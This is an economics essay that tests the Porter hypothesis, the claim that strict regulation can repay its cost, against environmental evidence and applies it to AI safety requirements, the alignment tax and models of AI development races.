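# When AI safety requirements pay for themselves and when they impose a real cost

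## The claim that regulation can repay its cost, and what safety costs in AI

The Porter hypothesis holds that strict, well-designed regulation can lead firms to innovations that repay some, all or more than all of the cost of complying. Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, made this claim about environmental rules in 1991, and economists have debated and tested it since. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) spend money, computing power and time on making their systems safe, and researchers call this extra cost the alignment tax. Some safety work makes a system less useful or delays its release, and some makes it more appealing to customers. Whether AI safety requirements can repay their cost is largely the question Porter raised about pollution rules, and three decades of research on those rules have produced definitions and methods that also apply to AI.

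### Porter's claim and the older view

Before Porter, nearly all economists held that environmental rules cost firms money. Pollution is an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction, so without a rule a firm has little reason to reduce it. A rule that forces it to do so removes some of its options and ties up labour and capital in work that earns nothing. Economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, described what this implied for a country with stricter standards than its rivals: higher costs, lower production, fewer jobs, smaller profits and the loss of some polluting industry to places with laxer rules.

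In a short essay in *Scientific American*, Porter argued that strict environmental rules "do not inevitably hinder competitive advantage" and often enhance it (quoted in Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013, *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*). Four years later, Porter and van der Linde (1995) made the full argument in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*. They call the older view static because it holds technology, products, processes and customers' needs fixed and assumes that firms have already found the cheapest way to work. Under those assumptions, a new rule can only add cost. Porter and van der Linde argue that real firms have patchy information and limited attention, so a well-designed rule can prompt a search that turns up something valuable.

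Porter and van der Linde called these improvements innovation offsets. A product offset is a better, safer or cheaper product. A process offset is a saving in how the firm makes it, such as higher yield, less downtime or less wasted material. They acknowledged that offsets do not always cover the cost of a strict rule, especially in the early years. Economists replied that a profit-seeking firm would have found such savings without a law.

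### Three versions of the hypothesis

The dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody was sure what the hypothesis meant. In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), Jaffe and Palmer distinguished three claims, and most later work uses their labels.

The weak version is that regulation causes certain kinds of innovation. Evidence for it would be firms doing more research, or registering more patents, under a stricter rule than they would have without it. If research and patenting stay flat or fall, the weak version is wrong for that case. A rise in patents for cleaner technology is enough to support it, even if firms cut their other research by as much.

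The strong version is that the innovation more than repays the cost. To support it, evidence must show that innovation made firms more productive or more profitable than they would have been without the rule. Higher profit alone is not enough because, as Ambec and colleagues point out, limits on pollution can raise prices by holding down output and keeping newcomers out of a market, and established firms then gain without inventing anything. A lasting net loss, measured over enough years for new methods to mature, would refute the strong version for the firms studied.

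The narrow version is that flexible rules, which set a result and leave the method to the firm, cause more innovation than rules that prescribe the method. Testing this requires comparing flexible and prescriptive rules that are about equally strict. Jaffe and Palmer could not do so because almost all American environmental rules at the time prescribed both the goal and the way to reach it.

Jaffe and Palmer's weak version also implies that regulation cannot raise a firm's profit. Suppose a firm picks the most profitable option from a set *X*, and a rule removes some options, leaving a smaller set *R*. The best option in *R* cannot be more profitable than the best option in *X*, since everything in *R* was already available. The firm may innovate to reduce its loss, but it cannot end up with a gain. The strong version therefore cannot assume that the firm was already choosing the most profitable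 option. Later writers, including Ambec and colleagues, use "weak" more loosely and leave open whether the innovation is good or bad for the firm.

The claim that regulation can repay its cost is hard to refute. Porter wrote that strict rules often help firms compete, and Porter and van der Linde expected innovation to reduce or even offset the cost of well-made rules in many circumstances. A single case can neither prove nor disprove these claims, and "often" and "many" set no threshold that a study could test. Bernard Sinclair-Desgagné, a contributor to The Environmental Forum's *The Porter Hypothesis* (1999), noted that a defender can always reply that the studies examined existing rules, and that those were not the kind Porter had in mind. It is more useful to ask how often rules repay their cost, and under what conditions.

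### The net cost of a requirement

Whether a requirement repays its cost comes down to a sum with three terms:

net cost = compliance spending + displaced research − innovation offsets

Compliance spending is what the firm pays directly for equipment, staff, testing and paperwork. Displaced research is the value of the projects the firm dropped or delayed to free people and money for compliance, an effect economists call crowding out. If compliance spending already includes the wages of reassigned engineers, displaced research should include only the profit their old projects would have earned beyond those wages. Otherwise the firm would count the wages twice. Innovation offsets are the savings and improvements the firm found while complying.

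Suppose a firm spends 10 to comply with a new rule and gives up other projects worth 2. While redesigning a process to comply, its engineers find savings worth 5, so the net cost is 10 + 2 − 5 = 7. The weak version holds for this firm because the rule caused an innovation, which covered half the compliance bill. The strong version fails because the savings would have had to exceed 12. Looking only at the innovation would make the rule seem to have paid off, while counting only the compliance bill would put the loss at 10.

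Richard Morgenstern, an economist who had studied the environmental spending that American manufacturers reported, explained in The Environmental Forum that these figures can understate or overstate the true cost of regulation. Most academic researchers had worried about understatement, because reported spending omits the value of other investment that environmental spending crowds out. Morgenstern's own estimates suggested a modest overstatement, but they did not particularly support the idea that innovation more than pays for the cost of a rule.

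The savings also come later than the spending, as the economists at Resources for the Future stressed, and a firm discounts future savings. At a discount rate of 8% a year, a saving of 5 that arrives after five years is worth about 3.4 today, which raises the net cost in the example from 7 to 8.6.

Porter and van der Linde's most surprising claim is that net cost can fall as a rule gets stricter. For example, a firm might meet a lax rule by adding a filter to the end of the pipe. If it spends 4, displaces research worth 1 and learns nothing, it loses 5. A strict rule might force it to redesign the process, spending 10 and displacing research worth 2. The firm then gains 1 if the redesign yields 13, but loses 7 if it yields 5, in which case it would have preferred the lax rule. Whether the redesign yields 13 or 5 is an empirical question that their argument doesn't settle.

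The sum covers only the firm's own money. A rule that costs the firm a net 7 but saves its neighbours 20 in medical bills is still a good rule. Only the strong version would justify regulation to someone who cared nothing about pollution, but a rule can also be justified by the harm it prevents, so the strong version's failure in a given case is no argument for repeal.

### How economists test it

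Studies mostly measure innovation by research spending, which reflects effort, or by patents, which reflect results. Neither measure is very good. Spending can rise without producing anything, and patents miss much of what Porter and van der Linde meant by innovation, which included design, marketing and customer support. Patent offices also classify patents by technology rather than by the industry that did the work. In Jaffe and Palmer's example, a carmaker's digital controller for fuel injectors would probably count as an invention of the electronics industry. Their data showed research spending rising with compliance costs, but not patents.

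Measuring stringency, or how demanding a rule is, is just as difficult. Many studies approximate it by compliance spending. But a firm may spend a lot because it responded inefficiently, and a rule so strict that it closes plants can leave little spending to record.

Economists usually test the strong version with total factor productivity, which is output divided by all measured inputs combined. If a plant makes 100 units of output from 100 units of input, its productivity is 1. A rule that adds 10 units of input and no saleable output lowers it to 100/110, or about 0.91. If the engineers then save 5 units elsewhere, it recovers to 100/105, or about 0.95. The strong version requires productivity to rise above 1. The working-paper version of *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2010) criticises studies that compare a year's rules with the same year's productivity, which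 leaves no time for innovation.

Each of these measures needs a comparison with what would have happened without the rule. The standard way to estimate that is difference-in-differences. Suppose plants in a state with a new rule went from 20 patents a year to 26, while similar plants elsewhere went from 30 to 33. The estimated effect is (26 − 20) − (33 − 30) = 3 patents a year. This assumes that without the rule both groups would have changed by the same amount. The assumption fails if a recession hits only one state. The comparison also fails if the rule shifts production to the comparison plants, because the rule then affects both groups.

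The choice of comparison can reverse the result. Jaffe and Palmer found that industries that spent more on pollution control did less research than other industries, but that research within an industry rose after its compliance spending rose. Comparing industries with one another had hidden this link because high-tech industries do a lot of research and spend relatively little on pollution control.

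A meta-analysis combines the estimates from many studies, usually giving more weight to the precise ones, and tests which features of a study are associated with positive or negative results. It can show, for instance, whether studies of whole countries find more favorable results than studies of single plants. It cannot correct a flaw that most of the studies share, and if journals prefer to publish striking findings, the average will be skewed toward them. Ambec and colleagues called for such an analysis in 2010, noting that researchers had by then listed 50 or more methodological and measurement problems that made the studies hard to compare.

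### What counts as a requirement in AI

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) applies Porter's hypothesis to AI. It states the hypothesis in its strong form and cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies as confirmation that environmental rules drive innovation. But that finding supports only the weak version, because a firm can innovate a good deal and still not recover the full cost of complying.

Porter's claim also concerned law. Some requirements on AI developers are laws, such as California's SB 53, which places obligations on frontier models, the most capable ones (*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*, 2025). But a requirement may also be a customer's condition for buying, or a safety policy that a developer has published for itself. A customer who insists on safety may pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents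 an economic model in which a travel agency loses reputation when its chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, so it has reason to pay the chatbot model's provider for more safety training. The provider may still invest too little, because it captures only part of the gain. (The economic model covers everyday errors like this, not catastrophes.) A developer's own policy brings in no such payment and does not bind its rivals, and the developer can rewrite it. Evidence about one kind of requirement therefore may not hold for another.

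### The alignment tax

An AI system is aligned, roughly, when it does what its developers and users intend. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the alignment tax as the extra cost of making a system aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. This includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, where there is no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the loss of all the system's usefulness, where the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

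Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned system. Leike proposed to measure it by the extra computing power that makes up the loss. If an aligned model matches the original only when it writes two answers and keeps the better one, it needs twice the computing power, and the tax is 100%.
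- A development tax is the added effort and expense. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the added delay. Alignment training for GPT-3 took about nine months. Later the team could do it in three, because it reused data and code.

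These figures come from the early 2020s and are useful mainly as illustrations. The categories fit fairly easily into the net-cost sum. Development taxes are compliance spending, and the same heading can include sales lost to delay and lost performance, which Leike converts into a computing cost. Leike's scheme leaves out displaced research because it compares a system only with its own unaligned version, not with what else the same researchers might have built.

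The tax can also be negative, when a safety method leaves the system more capable or cheaper. Whether it is positive or negative matters because developers compete. Suppose two developers each earn 10, and a safety method costs 1. A developer that adopts it alone also loses 3 in sales to its rival, so it earns 6 and the rival earns 13. If both adopt it, each earns 9. Each developer therefore earns more by skipping the method, whatever its rival does. If the method cost nothing and lost no sales, neither would have a reason to refuse it, and any small benefit, such as fewer embarrassing errors, would be a reason to adopt it. If it saved money, both would want it, provided they knew that it did.

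Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since API customers can easily switch suppliers. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though Leike added that the products differed in other ways. The same pressure shapes research. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that is simple to add and barely reduces capability.

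*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as a familiar result in economic models of AI races that competitors underinvest in safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence from a game in which participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They were playing an idealised game, not running companies, but the result suggests that a safety cost the leader can bear may be too much for the company in second place.

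Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two ways to deal with a positive tax: find the will to pay it, or do research that makes it smaller. A law that binds both developers in the example makes them more willing to pay. Neither loses sales to a careless rival, so safety costs each of them 1 instead of 4. But the law does not bind developers in other countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that governments may face the same trade-off between safety and speed if they think other countries are not adopting comparable measures.

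## Why a firm might gain from a constraint

A rule can leave a firm richer only if it leads the firm to do something profitable that it would not otherwise have done. Porter and van der Linde argued, mainly from company cases, that this happens often. Critics did not deny that such cases exist, but asked why a company that wants profit would need a law to make a profitable change. The answers economists have since proposed all involve a failure, either inside the firm or in its market.

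### Product and process offsets in practice

Raytheon, an American electronics company, used to clean its circuit boards with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1990 an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, and the US Clean Air Act required it to stop. Raytheon's scientists at first thought a complete phase-out would be impossible, but they eventually adopted a reusable cleaning agent based on terpenes. The new agent lowered operating costs (a process offset). It also raised average product quality (a product offset), because the old agent had occasionally harmed it.

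Regulations required Dow Chemical to close the ponds where it evaporated wastewater from scrubbing hydrochloric gas with caustic soda. Dow's engineers changed the process to scrub the gas first with water and then with caustic soda. The plant then needed less caustic soda, could reuse part of the waste as a raw material, and no longer needed the ponds. The change cost $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year, so it paid for itself in less than six weeks.

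At a Ciba-Geigy dye plant in New Jersey, new environmental standards led the company to re-examine its wastewater. It replaced iron in one step with an agent that left no sludge, and it stopped potentially toxic product from escaping with the water. Yield rose by 40% and the plant saved $740,000 a year. These savings did not keep the plant open. Porter and van der Linde mention in a footnote that it ultimately closed, but they don't say why, and the closure may have had nothing to do with the rules.

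Some of the savings in these cases exist only because of the rule. A 3M plant that coated tablets spent $60,000 to switch from solvent to water. The switch saved $15,000 a year in solvent and $180,000 in pollution-control equipment, which 3M presumably would not have needed without the rule. This made the switch cheaper from the start than the other ways of complying. But the strong version of the Porter hypothesis concerns the comparison with no rule, and on that basis 3M spent $60,000 to save $15,000 a year, which takes four years to recover.

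Little broader data existed. INFORM, an environmental research organisation, studied 181 waste-prevention measures at 29 chemical plants and found only one that had raised net costs. For the 27 measures with enough information, each dollar spent saved an average of $3.49 a year. The study covered only prevention, though, and compliance also includes treating the waste that remains. The plants also cited disposal costs as a motive more often than regulation.

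Porter and van der Linde expected such savings because pollution is often material that a firm has bought and failed to use. The economist Richard Schmalensee countered that nitrogen oxides often come from *efficient* combustion. Porter and van der Linde called this an anomaly.

### The objection from profit maximisation

Economists have an old joke that nobody will ever find a $10 bill on the ground, because someone would already have picked it up. Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, raised the same objection to Porter and van der Linde, arguing from economic theory and cost data that offsets are special cases. The theoretical part has four premises:

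1. The firm knows what its options are.
2. It chooses the most profitable one.
3. The rule removes some options or makes them more expensive.
4. Nothing else changes, including what rivals do.

It follows that the firm cannot gain. This reasoning, which underlies Jaffe and Palmer's weak version, is valid, so anyone who thinks a rule can raise profits has to reject at least one premise. Porter and van der Linde rejected the first two because they thought firms had incomplete information, limited attention and managers whose interests differed from the company's. Several later economists kept the first two and rejected the fourth.

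The data were just as unfavourable to Porter and van der Linde. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports Commerce Department figures from the article showing that the United States spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, and that the offsets came to less than $2 billion. Porter and van der Linde complained that cost studies tend to leave out the benefits of innovation, and that existing rules were badly designed. The first complaint may well be right, but the country as a whole would have broken even only if the official estimate had missed about 98% of the offsets. In making the second, they conceded that the rules of the time were not repaying their cost.

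Palmer and colleagues also objected to the choice of cases. With hundreds of thousands of regulated firms in the country, they wrote, it would be hard not to find some that had gained. If 200,000 firms faced a rule and one in a thousand profited from it, there would still be 200 success stories. Officials at Dow and three other companies that Porter and van der Linde had cited each said that environmental protection was a significant net cost to their company. This is consistent with the savings from Dow's redesign, because Dow could save $2.4 million a year on one process and still lose money on its environmental obligations as a whole.

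Porter and van der Linde acknowledged that a list of cases proves nothing about firms in general. Their best evidence against the joke about the $10 bill came from Green Lights, a voluntary programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency advised companies on saving electricity. Nearly 80% of the lighting projects that companies reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies carried them out only after joining. So firms do overlook profitable changes. But Green Lights only advised and encouraged companies, so it is evidence for free advice at least as much as for strict rules. Kriechel and Ziesemer (2009), in *The environmental Porter hypothesis*, count the advice as an implicit subsidy.

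### Failures inside the firm

Ambec and colleagues note that even if managers overlook profitable changes, a regulator may know no better than they do where to find them. An explanation of the strong version must therefore identify a failure and show how a rule would correct it.

Ambec and Barla (2001), in *A Theoretical Foundation of the Porter Hypothesis*, explain why a firm whose managers know more than its owners might pass up a profitable project, and how regulation could change that. Suppose, for illustration, that a research project would cost 6 and bring in 10, but only the manager will know how it turned out. The owners must pay the manager a bonus of 5 to get an honest result, so they would lose 1 and don't fund the project. In Ambec and Barla's model, regulation removes the advantage the manager gets from private information. If the bonus falls to 1, the owners fund the project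 and gain 3. They gain partly because the manager gets a smaller bonus, but the research would not have happened without the regulation.

Ambec and colleagues describe a later model, by Ambec and Barla, in which managers procrastinate. Innovation costs money now and pays off later, and a manager who cares too much about the present keeps putting it off. For example, suppose a project costs 10 this year and returns 15 next year, and the manager values anything in the future at half its worth. To the manager, starting this year is worth 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, while starting next year is worth (15 − 10)/2 = 2.5. The manager therefore plans to start next year, but makes the same calculation again when next year comes. A rule that requires the firm to start this year earns it 15 − 10 = 5.

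Other economists have assumed that managers avoid risk, dislike change or stick to routines. David Popp modelled firms that underestimate what uncertain research will earn. In his simulations, which Kriechel and Ziesemer summarise, regulation led firms to do research that often repaid the whole cost of the rule, though not in most cases.

These explanations apply only to firms that have the failure in question. A rule usually covers a whole industry, including well-run firms that must pay to comply but have no neglected projects to discover. A new competitor, a jump in energy prices or a better chief executive might also prompt a complacent firm to improve just as well as regulation.

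### Knowledge that leaks to rivals

A firm can also have sound reasons to pass up a good innovation. In a model by the economist Robert Mohr, which Ambec and colleagues summarise, competitors capture part of the return on a firm's research. Every firm therefore invests too little in technology that is both cleaner and more productive, and a rule that forces them all to adopt it can make them all richer.

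A simple game shows how a firm might gain from a constraint. Two firms use an old method and earn 10 each. A new method is better, but the first firm to adopt it pays for the early mistakes, and the other can copy the finished version later. A firm that adopts alone earns 8, while its rival earns 13. If both adopt at once, they share the cost of learning and earn 12 each.

| | Rival keeps old method | Rival adopts new method |
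|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps old method** | Firm 10, rival 10 | Firm 13, rival 8 |
| **Firm adopts new method** | Firm 8, rival 13 | Firm 12, rival 12 |

If the rival keeps the old method, the firm does better by keeping it too (10 against 8). If the rival adopts the new one, the firm does better by waiting to copy it (13 against 12). Waiting is the better choice in both cases, and since the rival faces the same figures, both firms stay at 10. A law that requires both to adopt would give each firm 12 before the cost of complying with the law itself, so both gain if that cost is less than 2.

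The mandate helps each firm by restricting the *other* one, so the objection of Palmer, Oates and Portney does not apply here. Their conclusion holds only if rivals behave as before. The mutual benefit also depends on the rule binding both firms. If it binds only one, that firm drops from 10 to 8 and its rival rises to 13. Porter and van der Linde claimed that firms can benefit from rules stricter than those their foreign competitors face, but the leaking of knowledge between firms does not support that claim.

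Remedies other than a mandate could also work. Suppose a patent let the first adopter charge the copier a fee of 2.5. A firm that adopted alone would then earn 10.5, which is more than 10. A firm that waited to copy would also earn 10.5, which is less than the 12 it would earn if both adopted together. Both firms would therefore adopt without a mandate. Joint research might work too.

### Product quality and foreign rivals

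Firms can end up in the same trap without any leak of knowledge. *Strategic Quality Competition and the Porter Hypothesis* (André, González and Porteiro, 2007) models two firms that each choose a high or low environmental quality for their product and then compete on price. Under some conditions both choose low quality, even though each would earn more if both chose high. A penalty on low quality can then raise both firms' profits. Whether customers also gain depends on how the change in quality affects the firms' costs.

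The result depends on how the firms compete. In *Vertical Differentiation in a Cournot Industry*, Lambertini and Tampieri (2011) changed the model so that firms choose how much to produce instead of what price to charge, and found that they may adopt the green technology voluntarily. A regulator would have to know how firms in the industry compete before promising them a profit.

Porter's original claim was about competition between countries. Simpson and Bradford (1996) tested it in *Taxing Variable Cost*, using a model of a home firm and a foreign firm. In the model, research reduces both the home firm's pollution and its cost of producing each unit. A pollution tax can commit the firm to doing more of this research. If the foreign firm competes less aggressively when it faces a stronger rival, the home firm may gain more in sales than it loses to the tax. Simpson and Bradford found that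 this happens only in very special cases. The home firm's gain also comes out of the foreign firm's profits, so countries cannot all benefit this way at once.

Kriechel and Ziesemer find a similar advantage in timing. Two firms can adopt a new technology early at high cost or later at lower cost, and the first to adopt earns more for a while. When both want to be first, each has an even chance, and racing to adopt early reduces the winner's profit. A small tax on the home firm for not adopting ensures that it will move first, so the foreign firm stops trying and the home firm earns more than it would have in the race. If the home firm would have led anyway, the tax only costs it money. Raising the tax beyond what is needed to secure the lead also reduces its profit.

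Being the first to meet a requirement gives a firm a lasting advantage only if others later face similar requirements. Porter and van der Linde accepted this, noting that American law had made US firms expert at cleaning up abandoned hazardous waste sites, but that this expertise would do little for them unless other countries adopted similar clean-up rules.

Kriechel and Ziesemer conclude that inefficient management and strategic competition both matter mainly in large firms. They cite Thomas Roediger-Schluga's interviews with research heads at 28 Austrian makers of paints, inks, coatings and adhesives, which faced new limits on solvent vapours. On average, the companies were spending half their research budgets on compliance. Large firms reported benefiting, while small ones reported suffering, and compliance displaced less of larger firms' other research. The sample is small and the evidence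 is self-reported, but the pattern fits the theory.

### Higher productivity with lower profit

*Environmental Policy and Competitiveness* (Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 1998) shows that a rule can make a firm more productive while lowering its profits. The firm in the model owns machines of different ages. Newer machines produce more and pollute less, but cost more. A tax on emissions makes every machine less profitable, so the firm keeps fewer of them, and under fairly general conditions it gets rid of mostly old ones.

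Suppose the firm has five old machines that make 8 units each and five new ones that make 12 each. Together they make 100 units, or 10 per machine. After the tax, the firm scraps three old machines, and the remaining seven make 76 units, or almost 11 each. Average productivity has risen by about 9%, but the firm is smaller, and the three scrapped machines were worth running before the tax. In Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw's model, profit falls steadily as the tax rises.

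The firm in the model loses less profit and cuts emissions more than a firm whose machines are all equally productive, because it can modernise as it shrinks. But any other increase in running costs could have the same effect on productivity. The effect is also not certain, since in a later model by Gustav Feichtinger and colleagues, an emission tax may make a firm's machines older on average. Researchers who find higher productivity after a rule therefore need to check whether firms also became more profitable or merely shut down their worst equipment.

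### Which of these failures AI developers have

Knowledge spillover is probably the market failure that AI developers share most clearly with other industries. Researchers publish their methods and change employers, and a company can adopt a rival's safety technique once the rival has worked out how to use it. OpenAI, for example, published the training method behind InstructGPT. Later developers can start from the version that worked without paying for the first developer's failed attempts.

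A leak alone does not make a safety rule profitable. In the game above, the new method raises each firm's earnings from 10 to 12 once both have it. In the earlier example of two competing AI developers, the safety method lowers them from 10 to 9. Developers hold back in both cases, and a rule changes what they do, but it raises their earnings only in the first case, where the method improves the product or saves money once everyone uses it.

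A manager under pressure to launch might also postpone safety work that would pay for itself within a year. Developers do much of this work before release, but many of the benefits, such as fewer embarrassing failures and tools that the next project can reuse, come later. AI companies search intensively for anything that makes their systems better, though, so they are less likely to have missed a large improvement than a dye plant that had never studied its wastewater. They are more likely to have missed something they don't measure. Porter and van der Linde thought that rules could help just by making firms collect information, and required tests for dangerous behaviour might reveal ordinary defects as well.

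It is less clear whether private information inside AI companies works as Ambec and Barla suppose. A research team may well know better than the executives whether a safety method works. But their argument also requires the rule to reduce what the company pays to get that knowledge, and it is not obvious that a safety requirement would.

A common standard could help developers whose customers will pay for safe products, and it might help most where those customers cannot judge safety for themselves. In that case a careful developer cannot charge more than a careless one, but a standard backed by inspections would let it prove that it is careful. *Strategic Effects and the Porter Hypothesis* (André, 2015) lists incomplete information among the explanations economists have offered for the hypothesis.

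Strict rules at home could give developers a head start over foreign rivals only if other countries later demand similar safeguards. The home developers would then already know how to meet them.

Correcting procrastination or leaks inside the industry does not make it profitable for a developer to prevent harm to outsiders, because the outsiders still bear the loss. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the loss falls on the hospital, whether or not it was the developer's customer.

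### Models of races and safety rules

Economists and computer scientists have put some of these failures into mathematical models of AI development. The models show what would follow from their assumptions, not what AI companies have done.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model a race between two teams for a large prize. A safe team pays for precautions in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* a disaster wipes out everything it has won. When the prize is large enough to outweigh the smaller earnings along the way, two conditions matter:

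- Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, because the unsafe teams' extra speed does not make up for the chance of losing everything.
- Safe conduct spreads by itself, as teams imitate whoever is doing well, only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1. This is harder to satisfy because an unsafe team that races against a safe one takes the whole prize.

If unsafe teams are twice as fast, safety is better for both teams once the risk of disaster exceeds 50%, but teams don't tend to adopt it on their own until the risk exceeds about 83%. Between those figures, teams tend to skip safety precautions even though all of them would gain if none did, so an enforced safety rule could make them richer. Below 50%, teams earn more by taking the risk, and punishing unsafe teams can slow innovation without benefiting any of them. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.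 They find that rewarding safe teams, for example by sharing knowledge or staff with them, avoids the problem and can speed up safe development.

In this model, when a disaster happens, the reckless team loses its own winnings and nobody else is harmed. If a disaster would also hurt the public, precautions could be worth requiring at far lower levels of risk, although at those levels they would leave the teams worse off.

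Often one company builds a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask which of them a regulator should target. In their model, the regulator first announces minimum levels of safety for the maker, the adapter or both. The companies then agree how to split the revenue. The maker builds the AI model to some level of performance and safety, and the adapter can improve it further. Revenue depends on the finished product, and each additional improvement costs more than the last. If either company withdraws, both get nothing. Laufer and colleagues also assume that penalties are strict enough to ensure compliance.

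In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters. Suppose customers pay 4 for each unit of safety in the finished product, and the two companies split this revenue equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding 1 unit costs 1 and adding 2 costs 4. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, because beyond that point the extra cost exceeds its half of the extra revenue. The product then has 2 units of safety, and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

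| Rule | Safety added by maker | Safety of product | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Adapter's product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Maker's model must reach 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Maker's model must reach 2 and adapter's product 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A minimum of 1.8 for the adapter lowers the product's safety from 2 to 1.8. The maker now knows that the adapter must reach 1.8 with or without help, so it stops spending on safety and keeps its half of the revenue. The adapter pays the full safety cost of 3.24 and is left with 0.36, just enough to stay in business. Laufer and colleagues prove that this backfiring occurs across a wide range of settings in which an unregulated maker would have invested something in safety and the adapter would have made a profit.

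Rules for both companies have the opposite effect. Each company pays the whole cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the resulting revenue, so each adds less than would be best for the two together. When both must add 2 units, product safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 3 to 4. As in the game about copying, each company accepts a constraint and benefits from the other's. In the full model, Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen minimums for both companies can raise both safety and performance above their levels under no rule or a rule for only one company.

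In the example, the extra profit comes entirely from customers who pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, and any required minimum would only add to both companies' costs. The model therefore supports the strong version only for kinds of safety that customers notice and value.

Tsoy also models a provider and companies that use its AI model, but finds no backfiring. In Tsoy's model, the companies compete with one another and bargain separately with the provider over access fees. Accidents become rarer as the provider and the companies collect more data for safety training, but with diminishing returns. For instance, if accident costs are inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, halving those costs takes four times as much data. Under these assumptions, a minimum safety standard increases investment in safety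 whether it applies to the provider or to the companies. Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Neither model has been fitted to data on real contracts between AI companies, so it remains uncertain whether a weak rule for adapters would backfire in practice.

Tsoy also finds that competition can lead companies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. A company that has fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, even though they are only a transfer within the industry. The provider, by contrast, may spend too little on safety.

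Tsoy assumes that additional safety training never makes the AI model less useful, which sets aside one of developers' main concerns. Even under this assumption, strict standards make AI systems safer but reduce the provider's profits. Tsoy warns that they might also slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

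## Does regulation cause innovation?

Most of the ways a rule could make a firm richer require the firm to innovate in response, and it may not. Economists have long reasoned that when an input becomes more expensive, firms look for ways to use less of it, and a pollution rule makes pollution expensive. But *The impact of environmental regulation on clean innovation*, a 2024 European Central Bank working paper by Benatti, Groiss and colleagues, lists several reasons why a rule might produce little invention. The rule may reduce output, and a firm that sells less gains less from any improvement. Firms also tend to invent in fields they already know, which favours their old technology. And there is often an easier way to comply than inventing something. When the American Acid Rain Program limited sulphur emissions, plants achieved nearly half of the reduction by installing scrubbers and the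 rest by switching to coal with less sulphur, which takes no research.

The weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation causes certain kinds of innovation, is testable, and most studies of environmental technology have found it true. It is much less clear whether firms did the resulting research on top of their other work or instead of it.

### Research spending and patents

Jaffe and Palmer followed American manufacturing industries over time and measured the stringency of regulation by compliance spending. When an industry's compliance spending rose by 1%, its total research spending rose by about 0.15%, as Ambec and colleagues report. For an industry that spends $100 million a year on pollution control and $1 billion on research, an extra $10 million of pollution control was associated with about $15 million of extra research. Jaffe and Palmer found no significant link between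 compliance spending and the number of successful patent applications.

The extra research may have produced nothing worth patenting. Or firms may have filed more environmental patents, but too few to show up in a count of all the patents the industry obtained. Later researchers therefore counted environmental patents separately. Brunnermeier and Cohen (2003) did this for American manufacturing industries and compared innovation with compliance costs from earlier years, which allows time for research to produce results. David Popp studied patents for equipment that controls sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides in the United States, Japan and Germany. Ambec and colleagues report that in all of these studies, environmental patenting was higher where regulation was stricter.

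Lanoie and colleagues (2010) used a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries instead of relying on patents and compliance costs. Companies that perceived environmental regulation as more severe also did more environmental innovation. But the companies reported both things themselves, and a manager who has just finished a difficult environmental project may well remember the rules as severe.

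Counting only environmental patents makes an effect easier to detect, but it misses any cuts firms made to other research. Jaffe and Palmer's figure for research spending covers everything an industry worked on, so it would have fallen if firms had cut spending on other projects by more than they added in response to regulation.

### Why compliance spending is a poor measure of stringency

Suppose two factories face the same emission limit. The older one must retrofit its furnaces at a cost of 10, while the newer one was built with cleaner furnaces and spends only 2. A researcher who measures stringency by spending would conclude that the older factory faces a rule five times as strict. If older factories also tend to belong to companies that do little research, strict rules will appear to discourage research, even if the limit had no effect on it.

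Jaffe and Palmer reduced this problem by comparing each industry with its own past, which removes constant differences between industries. This comparison does not remove differences that change over time, such as the age of plants, which regulation can itself affect. Nelson and colleagues (1993) found that air pollution rules significantly increased the age of equipment at American electric utilities in the 1970s. Ambec and colleagues suspect this happened because the rules were stricter for new plants, which gave utilities a reason to keep old ones running.

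Compliance spending also responds to innovation. A firm that invents a cheap way to comply will report low compliance costs and a new patent. If spending is the measure of how strict the rules are, that firm counts as evidence against a link between strict rules and innovation.

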